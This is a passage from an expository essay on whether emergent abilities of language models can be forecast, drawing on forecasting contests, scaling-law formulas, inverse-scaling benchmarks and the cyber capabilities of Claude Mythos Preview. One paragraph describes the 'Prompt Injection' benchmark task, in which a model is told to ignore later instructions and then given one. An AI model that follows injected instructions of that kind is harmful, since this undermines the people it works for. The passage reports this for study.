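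One failed forecast can't show that an ability was impossible to predict, since other methods may reveal signs of progress in models that still score at chance.

### What a forecaster can fail to foresee

A forecaster can be wrong about whether an ability will appear, at what scale it will appear, or how well models will then perform, and can make one of these errors without the others. For instance, Wei and colleagues saw loss improving in small models, which gave them reason to expect an ability eventually but no way to tell at what scale.

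It may also be that nobody thinks to test for the ability. Ganguli and colleagues traced this problem to the open-ended inputs of language models. One of their examples was AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to all of GPT-3's abilities.

They also tested whether language models could predict if a criminal defendant would offend again, a task they thought nobody should give to a language model. They gave models of increasing size descriptions of defendants in Broward County, Florida, drawn from a public dataset of more than 7,000. The dataset also includes risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that made such predictions. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

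The models also became more biased. Ganguli and colleagues compared how often each system wrongly predicted that Black and white defendants would reoffend. The ratio of the Black error rate to the white error rate was 1.92 for COMPAS. For the largest language model, it was 1.5 when the description left out the defendant's race and 2.21 when it included it, although the model made fewer of these errors than COMPAS for both groups. No one had trained the models for this task, and testing them only on standard benchmarks would not have shown that they could do it.

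Nobody can forecast a model's score on a task they haven't thought of, so a surprising result on such a task is, strictly speaking, a missing forecast rather than a failed one. Testing a wider range of tasks helps with this, but better extrapolation methods don't.

Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, similarly distinguishes predicting what a model of a given size will be able to do from predicting all the abilities such models could ever have. He thinks the full set is bounded because a model that learns by predicting human text needs only the abilities the text's writers had, and so should not develop any that are unknown to humans. Even if he is right, the bound is too loose to help a developer decide what to test. He contrasts these models with systems that learn by trial and error, such as the Go program AlphaZero, whose solutions have no such limit.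 Developers have since made trial-and-error training a standard part of building language models, so his argument is weaker for current ones.

### Word in Context

With Word in Context, it was unclear whether the ability would appear at all. Each question gives two sentences that share a word, and the model has to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both, so guessing earns 50%. The best system in *WiC* (2018), which introduced the benchmark, used BERT, a much smaller model than GPT-3, and scored about 15 points above chance and 15 points below humans. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 solved examples in its prompt, and Brown and colleagues got no strong result from any of the other phrasings they tried.

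GPT-3 also did poorly on other tasks that involve comparing two sentences, which suggested a common cause. GPT-3 reads text in one direction, so it processes the first sentence without information from the second, whereas BERT uses the words on both sides. Brown and colleagues thought this might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage on tasks that require looking back and comparing. The diagnosis was reasonable, and it implied that making the same kind of model larger might not help.

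PaLM, the same kind of model, did improve with size. Wei and colleagues reported that its performance jumped above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, a roughly ninefold increase in compute.

However, when the ability first appeared depends on which score is used. The PaLM result is for prompts with one solved example. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, a January 2022 paper on a model by Microsoft and Nvidia, reports 51.3% with one example and 58.5% with several. The test had 638 questions, so luck alone typically moves a score by about two points, and only the 58.5% is clearly above chance. By the score with several examples, then, a large one-directional model had passed chance before PaLM. Even GPT-3 got about 55% with several examples on this set of questions, but Wei and colleagues point out that its advantage over chance disappeared on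 the official test set and did not seem to come from scale.

More recent models do well on at least the easier versions of the task. In *WiC is Not WSD* (2026), which uses coarser distinctions of meaning, the larger Llama 3 and DeepSeek models scored over 90% on most words, including about 98% on "bank", but only 73% and 76% on "club".

### The MATH forecasts

Unlike Brown and colleagues, the forecasters in the 2021 contest that covered MMLU gave numbers. One of their other benchmarks was MATH, a set of problems from math competitions. The best score at the time was 6.9%. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had set up the contest, compared the forecasts for June 30, 2022 with the results in *AI forecasting one year in*:

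| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (recognizing images altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters correctly expected models to improve on MATH but misjudged how soon. They had predicted scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that rise surprisingly steep.

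The error was this large partly because of timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts came due. According to *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), earlier models had solved roughly 7% of the problems. If the contest had ended a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

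Minerva also relied on more than scale. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) describes training a general language model further on technical material, having it write out its reasoning step by step, and sampling many answers to each problem to select a final one. The contest asked for the best score anyone would reach by a certain date, so forecasters had to anticipate new techniques as well as larger scale. Their failure is good evidence that progress on MATH was hard to foresee in 2021, but weak evidence about whether someone could have predicted a large model's score from smaller models trained and tested in the same way.

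Low effort and the contest's rules probably don't fully explain the poor forecasts. The prize money came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, and the contest's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no such limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%, even with four more years of progress.

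Forecasts were much more accurate after another year of evidence. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, as he recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.

Forecasters have since predicted some very large changes accurately. In a survey on progress during 2025, they predicted the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard math problems. The starting score was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3 model. Their median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* They did worse on Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

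### Missed forecasts and wide forecasts

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the contest forecasters' 90% probability ranges. If the ranges were well judged and the four benchmarks were independent, the chance of two or more misses would be about 5%, which suggests that the ranges were too narrow. But better language models raise scores on MATH and MMLU together, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

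A forecaster who gives a very wide range can be just as uncertain about the future without making a mistake. If the forecast is "somewhere between 5% and 70%" and the result is 50%, the forecaster believed nothing false, but a developer could not have planned around the forecast. A forecast therefore fails if the result falls outside the range or if the range is wider than the user's tolerated error allows. The score is unpredictable for that forecaster in both cases, but only a miss is a reason to doubt the forecaster's judgment.

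An honest forecast range for MATH might have been wide. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that researchers had published MATH results for very few models by 2021, so forecasters had little to extrapolate from. The commenter thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easier to see afterward.

Predictions about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, are a more extreme case. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Ten months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that AI agents had found (Live Science, September 2026). The forecast was not wrong, since the event took place, but it covers 15 years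 and doesn't show how much probability the experts gave to the first year.

The question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, is stricter, requiring that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Seventeen forecasters put the median at December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030 and a 25% chance of one after August 2045, a range so wide that few outcomes could prove it wrong.

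In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interviewer from the Forecasting Research Institute asked a professional forecaster whether the Millennium question was harder than others. He replied that difficulty is "ultimately determined by how accurate or not people were". This rule works well for narrow predictions but less well for wide ones, which are seldom inaccurate because they cover so many outcomes.

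### How far ahead of the trend

Often nobody has recorded a forecast, and the earlier trend has to stand in for one. The research group AI Impacts used this approach to look for sudden advances in the history of technology, and measured each surprise in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* compares each new record with the one before it. If the old record was y₀ in year t₀, the new one is y₁ in year t₁, and progress had been running at r units a year, the new record is ahead of the trend by

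(y₁ − y₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀) years.

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new record of 800 would have taken 100 years at that rate but took only 5, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend. For exponential growth, the same calculation works with the logarithms of the records.

A steep curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high value. If a record doesn't change for a century and then jumps by a century's worth of expected progress, the formula gives zero, because the new record is exactly on the trend. A result can also be years early even if scores rise gently with model size. The contest forecasters' expected path for MATH reached 50.3% in mid-2025, so Minerva's score of 50.3% was almost three years early.

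AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 advances that each equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 that equaled more than a hundred. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. Chess program ratings showed no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures overstate how common jumps are.

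The result depends heavily on the curve used for the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which accelerates faster. Sparse or noisy records also make the trend much less certain. AI Impacts therefore kept a separate count of "robust" advances, where a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and the new record clearly broke from it. Only ten events produced a robust advance of more than a century. Similarly, if many lines fit the data almost as well as the best one, the forecast is wide, so a point far from the best line is not very surprising and doesn't necessarily mean the forecast missed.

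### Claude Mythos Preview

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) applies a similar measure to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April because of its hacking ability. It combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Most of them test exploitation, the use of a known software flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the index scores of models since early 2025 and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

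Even the low end of the range puts Mythos Preview ahead of the trend, but Epoch AI drew that trend line afterward. Two of the benchmarks that most separated the model from its rivals, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, became available only after the early comparisons with GPT-5.5. A forecaster in March could not have predicted a score on this index, so the seven months don't measure how wrong people's actual expectations were.

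The finding also doesn't extend to the other half of hacking, which is discovering flaws. The 21 organizations that Epoch AI tracked reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so the increase may reflect effort as much as ability. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library on which people had already used several AI tools. There was no suitable benchmark for discovery, so there are no earlier scores to show whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

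Whether a result seems surprising also depends on which version of the model is tested and which trend it is compared with. Some of the first tests used an earlier version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which led some people to conclude that the model was nothing special. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* relays an analysis by Ramez Naam, who used Epoch AI's index of general capability. Naam found that Mythos broke the trend of Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all companies, because earlier Claude models had been behind OpenAI's. By this analysis, Mythos would have surprised a forecaster who followed only Anthropic, but not one who followed the whole industry. Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the comparison was meaningful.

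A model can also be on trend and still surprise people. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argued that many people had not been paying attention to that improvement until Mythos came out. He added that a straight-line rise in benchmark scores can still bring a huge jump in practical impact. In that case, people could have predicted the score from the trend, but not what they would be able to do with a model that reached it.

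## Why neither criterion implies the other

A curve of scores can be sharp or gradual, and a forecast of it can succeed or fail. All four combinations occur:

| Shape of the curve | Forecast succeeds | Forecast fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | The loss of a language model as its training data grows | Tasks on which larger models do worse, until even larger ones do better |
| Sharp | Exact match on long answers, when the forecaster knows the accuracy per token | Four-digit addition, when the forecaster has only results from before the improvement |

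The exact-match case is a counterexample to Wei and colleagues' inference that sharp changes are unpredictable. The tasks with a reversing trend show that a forecast can also fail without a jump in the score. The evidence is stronger for some of these cases than for others.

Forecasts of loss have had the most direct test. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) used benchmark results for five language models with between 17 million and 1.07 billion parameters. They fitted several formulas to each model's loss after training on smaller amounts of text, then compared the extrapolations with its loss after training on larger amounts. A power law with a floor was typically off by between 0.03% and 0.17%, depending on the model. On a loss of 2.5, an error of 0.17% is about 0.004. Without the floor, the errors were about 10 to 22 times as large, so the forecast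 depended on a suitable formula even for such a smooth curve.

If token errors are independent, a forecaster who knows that a model will get 95% of tokens right can predict an exact-match score of 0.95²⁰, or 36%, on 20-token answers, even if smaller models got almost none right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's scores roughly fit this relationship, but they didn't use it to predict a score before measuring it. In practice, a forecaster would also have to predict the accuracy per token, and if it turned out to be 96% instead of 95%, the score would be 44% instead of 36%.

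Sharpness does make forecasting more demanding. Suppose a score rises in a roughly straight line through the middle of its transition, and a forecaster misjudges the scale at which the rise occurs by a factor of 1.5. The forecast will be off by about 7% of the full rise if the transition width is 2, and by about 28% if the width is 0.5. A forecaster with a fixed tolerance for error therefore needs a better estimate of where a sharp rise will occur, but can still forecast the rise if that estimate is good enough.

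### Trends that reverse

A gradual trend can mislead a forecaster by changing direction. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) studied tasks on which models get worse as they get better at predicting text in general. The tasks came from a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, whose entrants submitted a set of questions and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organizers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the trend was not specific to one model family. Together, the models ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize, and none met the criteria for the larger prizes.

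In Resisting Correction, one of the winners, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes, such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copy the mistake, while larger models more often correct it and so fail. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that what a larger model has learned about likely sentences outweighs the instructions in the prompt. Ten of the 11 winning tasks used a continuous score, the loss on the correct option, so threshold grading can't explain why performance on those ten declined.

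Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on prize-winning tasks and found that performance on several of them fell as the models grew, then rose again at the largest sizes, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. In another winning task, Prompt Injection, the prompt tells the model to ignore any later instructions and then includes one. Performance on this task improved with scale up to a point and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that even the direction of a trend among smaller models may not hold for larger ones.

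One of their explanations for inverse scaling also suggests why a trend might reverse. Some tasks contain an easier "distractor" task that a model can perform instead of the real one. NeQA's designers, for example, inserted "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. A small model that can't answer the original questions will score near chance. A larger model that can answer them but doesn't account for the "not" will pick the original answers and score below chance. A still larger model that does account for the "not" will score well. Each of these changes could happen gradually.

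A forecast can fail badly even when a score changes slowly. Suppose a score falls by three points with every tenfold increase in compute and then begins to rise at the same rate. A forecaster who extends the falling line over the next hundredfold increase will predict a drop of six points. The score will instead rise by six, so the forecast will be off by 12 points although the curve is nowhere steep.

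These examples show that such reversals exist but give little evidence of how common they are, because the entrants were looking for tasks on which larger models do worse. A forecaster who had studied other curves might also have expected some of the reversals. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting method built on the assumption that a rising error will eventually fall again, because that is what usually happened in earlier cases. That assumption would help with a U-shaped curve but not with Prompt Injection, where early performance improves steadily and gives no reason to expect a turn.

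### Broken neural scaling laws

Caballero and colleagues proposed their own formula for curves that change slope or direction. On a graph with logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, a broken neural scaling law is a series of nearly straight segments with bends between them, which they call breaks:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is the loss, error rate or other score, and x is the quantity that grows, such as parameters, training examples or compute. The symbol ∏ means that the brackets for all the breaks, numbered i = 1 to n, multiply together. The constants have the following roles:

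- a is the value that y approaches as x grows without limit
- b sets the height of the curve
- c₀ is the slope of the first segment
- dᵢ is the position of break i, as a value of x
- cᵢ is the change in slope at that break
- fᵢ is the sharpness of the break, where a smaller value means a more abrupt corner

Far below a break, x/d is close to zero, so the bracket is close to 1 and has no effect. Far above it, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(−c), which adds c to the slope. A curve that starts out flat at chance level has c₀ = 0.

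With one break the formula has six constants to estimate, and each further break adds three. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit to existing points proves little, and the real test is how well it extrapolates. Of the five formulas they compared, theirs extrapolated most accurately on 15 of 20 sets of language results and in 69% of image classification cases.

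They also fitted the formula to the seven smaller GPT-3 models and used it to forecast the largest, which has 13 times as many parameters as the next largest. They show that this worked on some tasks, but report that on many others, results varied so much between training runs that an accurate forecast would have needed considerably more than seven points. Seven points are also few for fitting a formula with at least six constants.

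The constant f measures how abrupt a corner is, not the transition width. If an error rate starts flat and has a perfectly abrupt break, the part of the error above the floor falls as (x/d)^(−c) beyond the break, which gives a transition width of 0.95/c. When c is 2, the width is 0.48 orders of magnitude, so the curve is very sharp. When c is 0.1, the width is 9.5 orders of magnitude, so the curve is very gradual even though the corner is just as abrupt. The two curves are identical before the corner, so a forecaster who has only points from that region will miss both changes.

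Under the formula, a curve with a flat start and a single break can't have a transition width below 1.34 × f, so a very narrow rise requires a fairly abrupt corner. Very sharp curves are therefore hard to forecast from their early points alone, but so are gradual curves that begin at an abrupt corner.

### Forecasting four-digit addition

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* classifies any curve with at least one break as emergent. That definition covers nearly every graph in the paper, including many that the paper's formula extrapolated well. The extreme cases combine a large change in slope with a very abrupt break, and the main example is four-digit addition.

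Caballero and colleagues trained a very small, single-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, only on addition. Each training run took less than two hours on one graphics processor. They varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008 and averaged over more than 1,000 seeds for each dataset size. Model size was fixed, so scale here means the amount of training data.

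The curve broke at about 415 training examples, changing from one power law to a much steeper one. The formula extrapolated the curve accurately only when the data used to fit it included some runs with at least 720 examples, 1.7 times as many as at the break. The largest training set had 1,008 examples, so the successful forecast extended to at most 1.4 times the size of the largest set used in the fit.

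Caballero and colleagues tested whether random variation between runs was the obstacle by replacing the measured results with exact values from the fitted formula, which is like averaging over infinitely many training runs. The extrapolation still failed unless the data used for the fit included points up to at least 415. Removing the noise let them forecast from much closer to the break, but not from well before it.

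The formula helps to explain why. The following table shows how much a coming break with c = 1 has already lowered the part of the error above the floor:

| Sharpness constant f | At half the scale of the break | At a tenth of the scale of the break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.000000001% |

A forecaster can detect a gentle break in advance because the curve starts to bend long before reaching it. An abrupt break also has an early effect on the curve, but one so small that even slight noise would hide it. If f is 0.02, the effect at half the scale of the break is less than one part in 10¹⁶, which is beyond the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. In pure mathematics, exact values along any stretch before the break would determine the whole curve, if it followed the formula exactly. The limit is therefore practical, but collecting more data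 of the same kind does little to remove it.

Caballero and colleagues drew three conclusions:

- If a curve has a sharp enough break, perfect extrapolation requires evidence up to some minimum scale, however many training runs the forecaster averages.
- If a further sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest scale in the evidence, there is currently no way to extrapolate past it.
- If a sharp break lies far enough below the largest scale in the evidence, results from before the break are often useless for improving the forecast.

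They give exceptions to the last claim, in which only one observation lies beyond the final break. A single observation can't determine a slope, so the accurate forecasts in these cases had to draw on results from before the break.

All three conclusions apply to a forecaster who sees only this curve. Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula only to earlier points on the curve they wanted to predict. The experiment didn't test what someone could predict if they also knew the model's accuracy on individual digits, or how other models had learned to add. It supports the limited claim in the abstract by Wei and colleagues, that nobody can predict emergent abilities "simply by extrapolating" from smaller models, but not their broader description of those abilities as unpredictable.

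The experiment also shows that a sharp ability can be either unpredictable or predictable. Four-digit addition was unpredictable from training sets of up to 400 examples but predictable from training sets of up to 720. The task, curve and formula were the same in both cases, and so was the sharpness. Sharpness alone therefore can't determine whether a forecast succeeds.

Later work on forecasting has treated unseen breaks as a limit too. Lee and colleagues point out that during a flat stretch, a model may have stopped improving or may be about to improve sharply. They trained their forecasting system on artificial scaling curves, many of which had breaks. When a curve only went down, they did not train the system to predict a break that was still to come. They reasoned that almost anything could happen at such a break, so allowing for it would make the forecasts excessively uncertain and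 less accurate. Their method gives ranges instead of single numbers, but for a curve that is still improving, the ranges assume no new break lies ahead.

### Adding more inputs to the formula

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula so that parameters, training data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate can vary together. When only one of these quantities varies, the new formula is by design still a broken neural scaling law, so a forecaster faces the same limit as before.

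Varying several quantities might offer a way around it. In the new formula, a break can depend on a combination of inputs, so its position on one axis shifts when another input changes. Suppose a break occurs wherever N × D² = 10³², where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach the break at 100 billion tokens, while one with 100 million parameters would reach it at a trillion tokens, using a tenth of the compute. A developer could find the break with the small model and then calculate where it will occur for the large one.

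This works only if some combination of model size (N) and training data (D) crosses the break within the forecaster's compute budget. If the break occurred wherever N × D reached a fixed value, every model would need the same compute to cross it, because training compute is about 6 × N × D. The forecaster would also have to train models of more than one size past the break to work out how N and D combine.

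Caballero, Jaini and colleagues also argue that, in general, including more relevant predictors can only improve a forecast or leave it unchanged, because additional information can't increase average uncertainty. That is true if the forecaster knows how the predictors relate to the score, but a forecaster who has to estimate the relationship from a few training runs can do worse with a more complicated formula, because it has more constants to get wrong. The new formula gives forecasters more kinds of evidence, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone can locate a sharp break before some training run has crossed it, so the limit found in 2022 still stands on that point.

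### The acceleration in pretraining loss

In 2026, a past trend in loss stopped holding without any jump in a task score. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Pachocki argued that developers should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

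*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, plots loss by release date for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. It fits two straight lines to the results, which meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

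A forecaster who extended the earlier line six months beyond the break would have predicted a fall of 0.011, whereas the later line gives a fall of 0.078. At the old rate, a fall of that size would have taken three and a half years. The loss was therefore about three years ahead of its trend, by the measure that AI Impacts uses for technological surprises.

Loss still changed gradually, although the slope of its trend changed abruptly. The probability that a new model typically gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at the old rate, and it rises by about 17% a year at the new rate. Loss is also an average over many tokens, so the trend could fail without a jump on any particular task.

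This record tracks loss over calendar time across models built with changing methods, not over scale within one model family, so it doesn't show that a scaling law failed. A scaling law predicts loss from quantities such as compute, and release date is a poor substitute for those. If compute grew by the same factor every year, a power law would make loss fall more slowly each year. A real acceleration must therefore come from faster growth in compute, better methods or both, and release dates can't separate these causes. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be a much better test.

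The acceleration has not made loss useless for forecasting either. In December, Jared Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still regards loss as a way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Part of the acceleration might be a measurement error. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokens hold more text on average, each one is harder to predict, so an equally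 good model would have a higher loss per token. That could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the old trend look too flat, but it would not explain why loss fell so fast afterward.

A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training. GPT-4.5 was an exception, a larger model whose loss was already similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once.

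If gw is right, people inside OpenAI who knew of the problem had reason to expect faster progress once it was fixed. The trend line gave no reason to expect this, and outsiders didn't even have the trend line, because OpenAI hadn't yet published its losses.

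## How the choice of model sizes and training runs affects the verdict

Most reports of emergent abilities are based on a handful of models, and often only one or two of those fall in the range of scales where the score rises. How abrupt the rise looks then depends heavily on the ratio in scale between each tested model and the next larger one.

Suppose accuracy on a task follows a logistic curve from 0 to 100% when plotted against the logarithm of model size, and rises from 10% to 90% as size increases tenfold. A developer tests two models, one ten times as large as the other, which happen to score 10% and 90%. If the developer adds three models between them, so that each model is 1.78 times as large as the one before, the five scores are 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%. The curve is the same, but the largest difference between neighboring models has fallen from 80 points to 25.

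Luck in the placement of the models matters too. If the developer with tenfold spacing had a model exactly at the midpoint, the scores would be 1, 50 and 99%, and the largest step would be 49 points. For any logistic curve, the largest share of the rise that can fall between two neighbors is

(9^r − 1) / (9^r + 1)

where r is the spacing in factors of ten divided by the transition width. A step of 80% of the full rise can therefore come from a width of one and tenfold spacing, or from a width of two and hundredfold spacing.

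The emergence score ignores spacing, so it changes when a developer adds models to a family, even if the curve stays the same. These illustrative families all contain the same five scores, with others added:

| Scores, smallest model first (%) | Emergence score |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 8, 80 | 16 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 8, 80 | 80 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 8, 80 | 113 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 8, 80 | undefined |
| 0, 0, 1, 8, 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 5.9 |

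The small models added in the second, third and fourth rows all score zero and provide no information about the jump from 8% to 80%. Yet adding two of them is enough to raise the family's score above the cutoff of 100 that Schaeffer and colleagues used, and adding a third makes the score undefined. Only the models added in the last row provide information about the jump, and they lower the score to about 6.

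### The gaps in the original evidence

Among the seven smaller GPT-3 models, each is at most 2.8 times as large as the one before, but the gaps at the top of GPT-3 and Gopher are much wider. The last two columns of this table give the largest share of a logistic rise that could fall between the two largest models in each family:

| Family | Two largest models (parameters) | Spacing | Transition width 1 | Transition width 2 |
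|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 7.1 billion, 280 billion | 39 | 94% | 70% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion, 175 billion | 13 | 85% | 55% |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 7 billion, 70 billion | 10 | 80% | 50% |
| PaLM | 62 billion, 540 billion | 8.7 | 77% | 47% |

Wei and colleagues listed the scale at which each ability emerged, and for seven of the nine specific few-shot tasks on their list, that scale is the largest model in the family. Such a figure is only an upper limit on where the ability emerges. They give 280 billion parameters for Gopher on MMLU, but the score could have risen above chance at any size between 7.1 billion and that. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same point about PaLM, which researchers often tested at only three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion), leaving its performance in between unknown.

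The Gopher graph that Ganguli and colleagues used as an example of an abrupt change is compatible with a very gradual curve. Suppose the MMLU score follows a logistic curve from 25%, the chance level, to 100%. If the model with 7.1 billion parameters scored 30% and the one with 280 billion scored 60%, the transition width would be 2.8 factors of ten. On that curve, a model with 710 million parameters would score 26%, which looks like guessing. If the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 26% instead, the width would be 1.7 factors of ten. These calculations rely on two points and an assumed shape, so they can't establish that the rise was gradual.

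One more model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters would have helped a lot in judging how sharply GPT-3's three-digit addition scores rose. A logistic curve through the scores at those two sizes predicts about 32% for a model with 40 billion parameters, which would mean a rise spread across the gap. A curve through the scores at 6.7 billion and 13 billion predicts about 82%, which would mean a steep rise that leveled off early.

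The verdict depends on the smallest and largest models tested as well as the gaps between model sizes. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, no GPT-3 model beat chance, so the curve for that family is flat, but Gopher's largest model scored more than 20 points above chance. When Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-Bench tasks, they also counted a task as flat if no model beat chance, and some tasks became emergent only once they included PaLM. Two of the researchers sorted the tasks by eye, because any rule for what counts as "near-random" would be somewhat arbitrary, and 40 of the 210 tasks fitted none of their categories.

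### A verdict from four sizes

In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) define emergence as a property of a model family, a task, a scoring rule and a prompt taken together, so the same family can have an emergent ability under one prompt but not under another. They say their verdicts hold only for the sizes they analyzed, because someone could always train a larger, smaller or intermediate model.

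One study tested CodeGen1-multi, a family of code-writing models with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. The tasks were fixing bugs, translating Java into C# and describing changes to code, with 100 test cases for each. For each combination of task, prompt and scoring rule, the researchers fitted a straight line to the four models' scores and measured how far the scores typically lay from it. They counted an ability as emergent if this deviation was above 0.10, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. They found no emergent abilities. The deviation passed 0.10 for only one bug-fixing prompt, where the largest model did worse than the smaller ones because it answered in a different format.

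This test could hardly have detected a jump, however. With parameters on an ordinary axis, the 16.1-billion-parameter model lies far to the right of the others, so its score pulls the line toward it. If the three smaller models had scored zero and the largest 67%, the deviation would have been about 0.08 by one of the two formulas O'Brien and colleagues used and just under 0.10 by the other, and the verdict would still have been "not emergent". The actual exact-match scores were close to zero for nearly every model and prompt, as they would be if all four sizes lay on the flat early part of a curve. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their results support the view that emergence may be an illusion, but the evidence is too weak to support it. They recommend testing more closely spaced sizes, and point out that developers can also test copies of a model saved during training.

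### Filling the gaps with other families

Another way to get closer spacing is to combine models from many developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with 77 publicly available models from 21 families.

The difficulty is that some families get much more out of the same compute than others. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, used over four times as much compute as the smallest Llama 2 model, but scored 31% on MMLU against Llama's 44%. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with a measure of capability, in three steps:

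1. They collected each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks and looked for weighted combinations of scores that captured most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%.
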